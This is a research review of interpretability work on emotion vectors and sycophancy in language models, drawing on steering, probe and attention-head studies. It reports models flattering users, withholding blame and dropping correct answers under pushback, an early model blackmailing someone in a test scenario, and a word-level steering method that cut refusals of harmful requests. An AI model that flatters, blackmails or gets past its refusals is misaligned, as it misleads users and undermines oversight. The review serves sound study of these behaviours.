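The most detailed study of emotion inside a model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, such as calm, guilt or desperation. The model wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

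They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, when the emotion should be apparent. If m_e is the average over all stories about emotion e, and m is the average of these over all emotions, the emotion vector is

v_e = m_e − m

Subtracting the average over all emotions, rather than over unemotional text, removes what emotional stories have in common and leaves what is specific to one emotion.

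The vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the main directions that together accounted for half the variation in its activations. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector, using the same subtraction that Yan and colleagues applied to activations. The main findings also held without this step. Most of the measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

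### Do the vectors follow meaning?

Vectors derived from a model's stories about named emotions could easily represent clichés rather than emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents and conversations, and each was most active on passages that fit its emotion. They also wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning, and the matching vectors were active on these too.

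In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied, from safe to dangerous. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, because the rest of the message stayed the same.

In a related prompt, the user says she feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even on the user's own words. She expressed no fear, so the vector must reflect the danger of her situation. A developer who read it as a measure of her feelings would wrongly conclude that she was afraid.

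To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77 percent of the time. The vectors therefore influence Claude's choices, but a preference between two activities is very different from a judgment about a user's conduct.

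### Whose emotion is it?

If a sad message raises the "sad" vector, the model could be representing the user's feelings or preparing a sad reply. To distinguish between these, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, the user complains that the last answer was useless. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the last token before the reply, a colon that opens the assistant's turn.

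The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.11. The values at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better than the values at the end of the user's message did, with a correlation of 0.87 versus 0.59. So the same vectors mostly describe the emotional content of the user's message while the model processes it, and that of the assistant's reply when the model is about to answer.

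They are local in this sense, and the researchers found no activity that represented the assistant's mood throughout a conversation. But earlier disclosures still matter, because a model can attend to earlier tokens. In one pair of prompts, a user says her marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was more active for the good marriage, and the difference was very large at the colon.

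The researchers also looked for separate representations of each speaker's emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found distinct ones for the present speaker and the other speaker. These are not permanently tied to the user and the assistant. According to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on the study, the same structure appeared when the researchers replaced the two labels with the names of arbitrary characters. *The Method Actors* (Annaswamy, 2026) describes the two sets as nearly orthogonal, which means that changing one would barely affect the other.

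A representation of "the other speaker's emotion" depends on who is speaking, so it is closer to a relationship variable than a user's age or income is, but it still describes only one party. A better candidate is a pattern that connects the two parties by pairing intense emotion in one speaker with calmer emotion in the other, as when someone soothes a panicking friend. The researchers caution that this pattern could be an artifact of the training data. It also doesn't indicate how close the speakers are, since a stranger on an emergency line would respond to panic in much the same way.

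### The "loving" vector and the sad user

In an example from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user writes, "Everything is just terrible right now." The "loving" vector becomes active before Claude's empathetic reply and stays active during it. The user has expressed no love for anyone, and given what the activations at the colon predict, the vector most likely reflects the caring stance Claude takes in its reply.

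The "loving" vector rose substantially at the colon in all eight contrasting messages, including one from a user who had just learned that honey never spoils. This suggests that the rise is not specific to emotional disclosure, and part of it may occur at the start of any reply by Claude. To show that disclosure adds to the rise, researchers would need to compare its size after matched messages with and without a disclosure.

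A rise in "loving" doesn't necessarily lead to approval either. Another of the eight users had put all her retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended, a decision similar to the restaurant investment planned by the woman in the first section. The "loving" vector rose there too, but Claude began its reply by saying it was concerned about her decision.

### Pushing toward and away from warm emotions

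Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors causally influence sycophancy in Claude. *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament* reports that steering Claude strongly enough toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while suppressing these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. Annaswamy adds that the "loving" vector was also active without steering, in the parts of replies where Claude gave in too readily to a user's criticism.

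Steering toward "calm" is hard to use as a safety measure because it could prevent blackmail but make the assistant flatter its users. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 percent of runs of a test scenario. Steering it toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it toward "calm" lowered the rate to zero.

An independent replication used nearly the same method on Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. It built vectors from 600 stories per emotion, then steered the models while they answered 100 messages containing claims such as delusional beliefs and bad business ideas. Another language model rated whether each reply endorsed the claim and, separately, whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

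| Model | Pushed toward warm emotions | Pushed away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More sycophantic | Less sycophantic, harsher |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | More sycophantic, warmer | Less sycophantic, harsher at strong settings |
| Gemma 3 27B | More sycophantic, warmer | No harshness at any setting |

Without steering, Qwen was sycophantic in about 20 percent of replies and Gemma in about 17 percent. The effect of positive emotions carried over to both models, although the replication used "happy", "loving" and "proud" and left out "calm". The harshness is less general. Gemma may differ from Qwen, or the steering may have been too weak in Gemma, where it reached only 0.2 times the typical activation size, compared with 0.5 in Qwen.

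The replication also tested whether the positive vectors raise sycophancy because they overlap with a tendency to seek approval, which training on human approval might have taught the models. A direction built from stories about approval-seeking and people-pleasing did raise sycophancy, to about 80 percent in Qwen and 62 percent in Gemma, but it also pointed partly toward positive emotion. When the researchers subtracted that overlap, steering with the rest of the approval-seeking direction did not raise sycophancy. In Qwen the rate was about 18 percent, close to the rate without steering. When they subtracted the overlap from the positive-emotion direction instead, the rest of that direction still raised sycophancy. In these two models, the approval-seeking direction therefore seems to raise sycophancy through its overlap with positive emotion. This doesn't establish why positive emotion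 has the effect, and training may have paired a pleasant tone with agreement. The result for the rest of the approval-seeking direction also serves as a control, because it shows that not all steering of that kind makes Qwen more agreeable.

Other work supports the reported layout of the vectors more than their reported effects. In Claude, the main direction along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

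In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered models along valence and arousal (how intense an emotion is) and measured how often the models chose the multiple-choice answer that matched the user's stated opinion. On political questions, Llama 3.1-8B did so 78 percent of the time without steering, 84 percent with arousal raised and 61 percent with it lowered. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect.

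This fits poorly with the result in Claude, where "calm", a low-arousal emotion, raised sycophancy. "Calm" is also pleasant, so its valence may matter more than its arousal, but valence had inconsistent effects in Llama. Pushing toward unpleasant emotion cut agreement on the political questions to 47 percent, while on a survey about language technology, pushing toward either pleasant or unpleasant emotion reduced agreement. The tasks also differ, because choosing a survey option involves none of the reassurance or flattery that a written reply can contain.

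Sun, Yan and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no attitude toward the user. Words that begin refusals, such as "can't", lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from words that begin compliant answers, such as "Here", so steering could change behavior by making some words more likely. When they held the scores of 21 such words fixed while Llama wrote its answers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 26 percent. Fixing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. They ran this experiment only on refusal, and first words like "Here" should matter less on a multiple-choice test. Steering toward "loving" might still make the model more likely to open with "Yes" or "That's wonderful", and the rest of the reply might follow from that opening.

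### What happens to judgments of the user

None of these steering experiments starts with a user confiding in the model. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon et al., 2026) does, but it examines only the models' behavior. The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion.

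The researchers gave each model every post in two forms. In the first, they asked for comments on the actions of "the narrator" or on an anonymous person's opinion, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. In the second, they sent the post alone, as though the user had written it. GPT-4.1 then labeled the stance of each reply, and its labels agreed substantially with human annotators' labels.

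In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone who was a jerk in college, says nothing, and pushes the jury to convict, which leads to 18 years in prison. When the juror was someone other than the user, a model described this as highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the juror was the user, it wrote that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the model was also told that the user had been feeling sad lately, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

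Even without any mention of emotion, the models withheld many of their criticisms from users. Among the posts whose narrator a model had blamed, Claude did not blame the same person as the user in 27.7 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B did not in 46.3 percent. These figures probably overstate the effect of addressing the author, because only the prompts about a narrator explicitly asked for an evaluation. A model might leave out a verdict partly for that reason, although people who post on that forum usually want one.

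The comparison between emotional states avoids this problem, since every version presents the post as the user's own. The researchers stated in the system prompt that the user had recently been sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. Averaged over the seven models, loneliness raised the rate at which models withheld blame by 12.9 percentage points, and distress raised it by 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion.

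Li and colleagues interpret the emotional state as a signal of vulnerability. That can only be part of the explanation, because joy also raised the rate, by 7.8 points. Loneliness raised it by about 5 points more than joy did, so more than half of loneliness's effect also occurs with a user who is doing well. Some of the effect might come from mentioning any personal detail, since Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations can make models more lenient. The experiment did not test a system prompt with an unemotional detail, such as that the user has recently moved house.

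The effect on Claude depended on how the emotion was disclosed. A line in the system prompt had a modest effect. When the user had mentioned feeling distressed in an earlier message and Claude had replied, its rate of withheld blame rose by 16 percentage points. Of the 188 posts (94 percent of 200) in which Claude had blamed the narrator, this is a rise from about 52 posts to about 82. This version is more realistic, because users who confide in a model write such messages themselves. But it also adds Claude's own reply to the context, and a sympathetic reply could make the next one more sympathetic.

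The labels for this forum had only two values, and a reply that did not suggest the user had acted wrongly counted as clearing her, even if it did not excuse her. Some of Claude's 30 additional posts may therefore have received sympathy but no verdict.

This is visible on the other forum, where the labels include taking no stance. When a model had disagreed with an opinion in the independent evaluation, negative emotions mostly turned the disagreement into a reply with no position, and rarely into full agreement. In GPT-4o, the rate of this shift rose by 63.2 percentage points when the user was angry and by 57.9 when she was distressed. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 posts, so 63.2 points is about 24 of them. Claude hardly changed on this forum.

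Models avoided taking a position by discussing the least controversial part of a post, restating the opinion and calling the matter complex, or comforting the user. GPT-5 sometimes asked questions instead. Replies without a stance scored highest for emotional warmth, so a user may not notice that the model hasn't answered her question.

A smaller experiment found the reverse for one kind of disclosure. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added emotional remarks to requests for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems. Compared with requests that had no remark, GPT-4o mini gave less positive feedback when the remark was insecure and usually more positive feedback when it was joyful. An insecure remark may suggest that the work is weak, which a remark about loneliness would not. But GPT-4o mini also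 wrote most of the remarks and rated the feedback, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so this is weak evidence against the larger study.

### The link nobody has tested

Together, these studies suggest that a user's disclosure of distress increases the activation of the "loving" vector, which in turn leads the model to soften its judgment. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that the vector is active in replies to a sad user and that increasing it raises sycophancy. Li and colleagues showed that disclosure softens judgments. Both studies examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the change in the vector causes the change in judgment.

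The two bodies of work are also not fully consistent. Steering toward positive emotion makes models endorse claims, whereas disclosures of negative emotion mostly make them evasive. On the opinion forum, negative emotions even tended to reduce shifts from partial to full agreement. Disclosure could work through a different mechanism, such as a representation of the user's distress that suppresses criticism without making the reply more loving.

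To test the chain, researchers could give an open-weight model the same posts with and without a disclosure and measure how far the activation at the last token before the reply extends along the "loving" direction d. They would then rerun the version with the disclosure and reset only that amount. If s₀ is its value without the disclosure and d has length 1, the new activation is

x' = x + (s₀ − x·d)d

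For example, if d is (1, 0), x is (5, 2) and s₀ is 3, then x' is (3, 2). The prompt would still contain the user's statement that she is distressed, but the "loving" direction would be no more active than if she had not said so. If this reset restored the criticism and resetting a random direction did not, the rise in "loving" would be part of the reason the criticism disappeared. Because the vectors are local, researchers might have to repeat the reset at every token of the reply. They should also try resetting a direction for the user's distress.

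Many of the tools for this research already exist. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream to estimate a user's overall distress up to that point in the conversation, using both emotional-support dialogues and ordinary chats. Another language model labeled the distress from the text, so the probes would need to be compared with predictions based on word counts. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) comes close to the missing test because it uses both probes and steering to study how the framing of a mental-health prompt changes the kind of response a model gives. However, its probes use the last token of the finished response, so they may detect what the model wrote rather than what led to that response.

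Such a test could also fail for technical reasons. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions in activations that could be used to detect empathy, but steering along them had at most a partial effect. In Qwen, the strongest steering raised a score for emotional responsiveness by only about 26 percent of the naturally occurring gap. If resetting "loving" restored only some of the criticism, the rest of the effect could depend on another direction, or the vector could be an imperfect estimate of the one the model uses.

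### When gentler feedback is appropriate

Thoughtful people also speak differently to someone in distress, so a change in a model's replies after a disclosure is not a fault in itself. Li and colleagues partly accounted for this by labeling stance separately from tone. They would count a reply as blaming the user if it opened with sympathy and hedged its wording but still told her she had been wrong. Their results therefore concern whether replies left out criticism, rather than how gently they expressed it.

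Leaving out criticism can also be right. A friend might comfort someone tonight and raise the mistake tomorrow, but Li and colleagues measured only one reply to each post, so they could not tell whether criticism was delayed or omitted. Distress can also affect blame, since people judge a cruel remark less severely when the speaker was under great strain. Someone who shares an unpopular opinion has not necessarily asked for a rebuttal, so a noncommittal reply on that forum is easier to defend than one to a user who asks whether she was wrong.

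These considerations don't account for all of the results. The models also blamed joyful users less, though joy neither excuses bad conduct nor makes a person fragile. Users disclosed only how they had been feeling lately, without connecting the feeling to what they had done. In the juror's case, the defendant most needed the criticism to be made. The argument from kindness is even weaker for matters of fact, and Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a user's sadness makes models agree more with false beliefs, especially if the models have been trained to be warm.

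Whether delaying criticism is harmless depends on what the user will do in the meantime. A model that comforts a lonely user about an old quarrel can return to her part in it later. The woman with the restaurant plan intends to resign on Monday, so if a sympathetic reply leaves out the risk to her savings, a later warning may come too late. Researchers could continue each conversation for several turns and check whether the model raises its criticism before the user acts.

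## How agreement is represented and what feeds it

Status, closeness and emotional disclosure can make a model sycophantic only if they affect the computation that determines whether it agrees with the user. Researchers know more about that computation than about any relationship variable, because agreement is easy to test. The user states an answer, and researchers check whether the model adopts it.

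### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) distinguishes three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, a user says she believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5, although it answers 6 when nobody suggests otherwise. In genuine agreement, she says 6 and the model answers 6. In sycophantic praise, the model tells her "You are brilliant", whether or not it agrees with her.

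This study counted any exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic. A later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), counts only praise that exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given the ability expected of that user. For example, warm congratulations for an easy sum suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. Giving the right amount of praise therefore requires a model of the user, though not an estimate of the relationship. By the paper's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 41.9 percent of its responses on moral reasoning and 1.3 percent on economics questions.

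### Where the two kinds of agreement separate

The 2025 study used one set of arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, keeping only questions the model could answer correctly on its own. The researchers built a direction for each behavior from activations at the end of the reply, using the usual difference of averages, and compared the directions layer by layer in Qwen3-30B.

| Layers | Cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement | Cosine between praise and either kind of agreement |
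|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | About 0.99 | Below 0.2 |
| 25 | About 0.07 | Below 0.2 |
| 30 onward | Moderately higher again | Below 0.2 |

In the early layers, the model distinguishes agreement from disagreement but does not distinguish between the two kinds of agreement. By the middle layers, it separates the two kinds almost completely. The representation of praise stays nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

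The researchers then steered along each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
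| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In another test, they removed the directions for two of the behaviors from the activations and could still steer the third. The effects were smaller on harder material. In conversations where a user presses a false assumption for five turns, steering Qwen toward sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering it toward genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier.

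Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that each behavior has its own representation. For the two kinds of agreement, a simpler explanation also fits. Suppose the model encodes only whether its answer matches the user's and whether its answer is true. Put agreement on one axis and truth on the other, and let k be the strength of truth relative to agreement. Genuine agreement then lies at (1, k), sycophantic agreement at (1, −k), and the two kinds of disagreement at (−1, k) and (−1, −k). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to (1, k) and (1, −k). Their cosine is

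cos = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

This is 0.99 when k = 0.07 and 0.07 when k = 0.93. So the measured cosines may show only that the model registers agreement in early layers and truth in later ones.

The same explanation predicts the steering results. Steering along (1, −k) favors answers that agree with the user and answers that are false. When the user is wrong, her answer is favored on both counts, so sycophantic agreement rises. When she is right, the two effects favor different answers and largely cancel, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Developers can use the direction equally well under either explanation. But it represents how the answer relates to the user's claim and to the facts, so finding it is no evidence of how the model represents the user.

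### Facts and opinions

Most of this research uses questions with a correct answer, but many of the things people ask a chatbot to approve have none. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual and opinion conversations. In the factual ones, the assistant has corrected a false claim, the user pushes back, and the model either gives in or keeps its correction. In the opinion ones, the assistant has declined to take a side, and giving in means endorsing the user's view.

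They trained probes on one type and tested them on both. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one (0.5 is chance).

| Probe trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |

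The steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion vector shifted the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector shifted it by only 19. So Gemma seems to represent the two types similarly, while Llama seems to represent them mostly separately. Depending on the model, a fix tested on trivia questions might do little for the woman with the restaurant plan.

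Applying Llama's two vectors separately reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for a single combined vector. Some of that gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

Baez and colleagues took their activations at the end of the finished reply, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, so both groups may be detecting words like "You're right" in the reply. To learn what made the model write those words, researchers have to examine activations from before they appear.

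### Attention heads that respond to the user

Attention heads move information between tokens, so they are a natural place to look for the user's influence on the answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer factual questions and then challenged them with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a probe on each head and steered the heads whose probes worked best. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering these heads lowered the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7 to 25.0 percent. Steering the residual stream lowered it only to 44.2 percent, which was no better than steering the heads in random directions (42.7 percent). In Gemma-3-4B, steering the heads lowered the share from 40.7 to 34.4 percent.

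In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the end of the conversation, including the user's expression of doubt and the model's apology. The 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. Genadi and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They measured attention while the model wrote its apology and second answer, so the heads with the most accurate probes may simply attend more to recent text.

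Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, intervened on heads directly. They ran each question with and without a user's wrong opinion, then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer, the head's effect is

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

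For example, if Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, and patching one head raises Δ from −2 to 1, that head accounts for (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5 of the change.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion starts to affect the last token around layer 12, but the model doesn't select an answer until layer 17. The medical experiment with physicians' hints also found the takeover at layer 17 in this model, but a stated opinion evidently affects the model several layers before the logit lens can detect it.

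A small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user wrote out an answer without its letter, when she gave her opinion only after the model had answered, and when she described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The heads therefore seem to carry information about which answer the user prefers, rather than copy a word. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads.

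When the user only asked "Are you sure?" and proposed no answer, the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Doubt and a stated opinion therefore work partly through different heads, and a relationship variable might affect one without the other.

It is also unclear how specific this machinery is to social cues. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four cues that point to a wrong answer: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example in which the same question had the wrong label. In three models, resetting the same eight heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answers that these cues had changed, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. These heads lie in middle and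 late layers, so many of them may select answers rather than carry opinions. Still, apparent deference to a person may partly be a general tendency to follow any cue that points to an answer.

The heads also exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Gupta and colleagues trained a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no such cues. In chat format, it gave in about as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Placing eight unrelated dialogue turns before a question also made the base model give in on 46 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, while the same text without the user and assistant roles made it give in on none. This fits Sun, Jun and colleagues' finding that agreement depends on having an addressee, whoever the addressee is.

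### A direction that also suppressed correct agreement

Researchers usually judge a vector meant to reduce sycophancy by whether the model agrees less with users who are wrong. A vector that made the model disagree with everything would pass this test. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, therefore presents the model with both sides of each topic. The user says in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round, or in one that cats are better than dogs and in another the reverse.

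Buchan's vector for Llama-3-8B points from the activations that precede agreement to those that precede disagreement. Before steering, the model agreed with both sides on seven topics, nearly all matters of taste, at an average rate of 93 percent. Steering with the vector cut that rate by 89 percent. It also cut the model's rate of agreement with true scientific statements, originally 96 percent, by 14 percent, making the model less likely to say that the Earth is round.

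The model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, which occupied different regions of activation space and differed more than random splits of the same data would. The vector, however, extended about equally into both regions. This is to be expected, since Buchan built it from all agreeing and all disagreeing answers, without labels for which agreement was sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues used such labels and steered more selectively, so the two results are compatible.

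Buchan proposes routinely testing both stances, and his study includes other useful checks. He compared topics with similar starting rates of agreement, since agreement can fall furthest where it is highest. A random direction produced a gap of 7 points between the two kinds of topic, compared with 75 for the real direction. For 12 new topics, he also predicted the size of steering's effect from how often the model agreed with both sides, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.84. But the study mainly covers one model, and the same method hardly worked on Mistral-7B.

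Other methods have the same side effect. Gupta and colleagues cut a Gemma model's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of normal. This removed 75 percent of the harm from wrong suggestions and 76 percent of the benefit from correct ones. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models they tested.

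### A direction that disappeared under testing

A reported direction may also not exist. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then pushed back on their answers. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time. The researchers looked in the residual stream just before the second answer for a direction that would predict whether the model was about to give in.

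A pilot with 52 conversations seemed to find one, with an AUROC of 0.81. But each activation in Qwen contains 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers and so few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. The researchers therefore used four safeguards:

- They tested the direction only on questions left out when computing it. Different conversations about one question are nearly identical, so leaving out single conversations would not have been enough. On the pilot data, the AUROC fell to 0.53.
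- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
- They ran the procedure on a distinction that must be present, namely whether the prompt contained any pushback. It scored 1.000 in both models.
- They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance.

With the full data, the best score in Qwen was 0.582, just above the 0.574 that shuffled labels could plausibly reach. The best score in Llama was 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Both models failed, so the researchers did not intervene on the directions.

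The result rules out less than it may seem to. Prompts with and without pushback differ in length and wording, so telling them apart perfectly doesn't show that the procedure could find a faint signal. Both models are also tiny, and Genadi and colleagues' results suggest that the residual stream may be the wrong place to look.

The earlier studies that succeeded set up their tests differently. Baez and colleagues read activations after the reply, when the model had already given in. Buchan read them before the reply and predicted agreement on new topics with an AUROC of 0.81, but his topics differed greatly. The model reliably rejected a flat Earth and agreed about cats, so recognizing the kind of topic would have been enough to predict agreement. Aamir and Bin Adil removed that shortcut by comparing conversations about the same question. A probe for closeness would need the same precautions,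 especially if it were built from a few dozen conversations.

### The argument that relationship drives deference

The idea that a model defers to users because of how it stands to them depends on three premises:

1. The model encodes the relationship variable.
2. The parts of the model that choose the answer read that variable.
3. Changing the variable alone changes how often the model agrees.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly about the user alone. Models encode something about a user's expertise and emotional state, but no published experiment has shown that they encode her status relative to the assistant or her closeness to it.

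On the second premise, Chen and colleagues have shown that the parts of the model that choose the answer use information about what the user thinks. Their experiments did not vary who the user was, but a result from Gupta and colleagues suggests that the user's identity may matter little, at least in a small model. When a user told Gemma-2-2b that she knew nothing about the topic and was almost certainly wrong, it still chose the option she named on 71 percent of questions, compared with 14 percent for the same option when she named none. A mechanism that took the speaker's credibility into account should have discounted her suggestion.

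A physician's rank affects answers, so information about a source must enter somewhere before the layer where the averaged authority vector failed, perhaps through the early heads.

Chen and colleagues' method could test the second premise. Researchers would give a model the same wrong opinion from a close friend and from a stranger, then copy the outputs of the opinion heads from one run into the other. Because the opinion is the same in both runs, any change in agreement would have to come from other information those heads carry about the user. If agreement didn't change, the relationship might still affect it through other heads.

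The third premise can be tested without looking inside the model, by changing only the words that describe the relationship. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) did this with 14 open-weight models and about 42,000 factual questions. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.02 between users who called themselves experts and those who called themselves non-experts, and between users who said they would evaluate the answer and those who said they always trusted AI.

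One framing that sounds like solidarity had a large effect. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", with X a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.28. An opinion attributed to an unnamed expert lowered it by 0.16. But the user has just said what "we" think, so X correctly answers the question as worded. Seo and colleagues also tested a version that ends with "What do you think the answer is?", which avoids this problem, and they attribute most of the effect of "we" to the version that uses it twice.

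Aamir and Bin Adil's four kinds of pushback give mixed evidence. These are the percentages of correct answers that each model exchanged for wrong ones:

| The user | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the model is sure | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Reports that everyone else disagrees | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Claims to be an expert | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Is upset by the answer | 37.7 | 52.4 |

Claiming expertise worked no better than asking "Are you sure?" in either model. Being upset worked significantly better than simple doubt in Llama and significantly worse in Qwen. The messages also differed in how they disputed the answer, so not all of these differences come from the user's status or feelings.

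The third premise has stronger support on personal matters. Li, Menon and colleagues found that a user's loneliness or distress made models withhold blame. Steering a model toward warm emotions also makes it agree more, but this changes the model's stance rather than any estimate of the relationship.

### What the casual framing changed

The largest effect of a relationship word comes from Buchan's study. His main prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation, and the model agreed with both sides on seven topics. When he repeated those topics with two other prompts, the agreement almost disappeared.

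| | Casual | Neutral | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Friend | None | Expert |
| What the prompt asks for | A genuine opinion, "not a balanced analysis" | Yes or no, with a brief explanation | An honest assessment |
| How it presents the view | "I think" | As a bare statement | "A user claims" |
| Agreement | 93% | 5% | 2% |

Buchan interprets the casual prompt as creating a social situation in which the model puts agreement ahead of its own assessment. Only one of the prompts makes the model a friend, but they also differ in register, from casual to formal, and in task. A model that must give an opinion on cats and dogs without balancing the two has to pick a side, and the user has just offered one. If the model instead has to judge the statement "Cats are better than dogs", it can reasonably reject both the statement and its opposite, because neither is a fact.

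The neutral prompt doesn't attribute the view to anyone, so a model that rejects the view is not resisting a user's opinion. The 5 percent under this prompt therefore doesn't measure sycophancy in the same sense as the 93 percent under the casual prompt. Buchan also chose the seven topics because the model agreed with both sides under the casual prompt. This raises the 93 percent somewhat, but it could hardly explain a gap this large.

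Even when the casual prompt framed the user as a friend, the model agreed with false scientific statements less than 6 percent of the time. The framing increased agreement where agreeing did not make the model less accurate, so these results are little evidence of whether the model would give a friend a wrong answer to a factual question.

The word "friend" could also affect agreement by giving the model an agreeable character to play. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable roles went with more sycophancy in 9 of 13 models, although playing a role often made models less sycophantic than playing none. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering models toward roles such as a skeptic reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 percent as much as a purpose-built vector did. Evidently, changing the model's character can change how much it agrees even when its relationship with the user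 stays the same.

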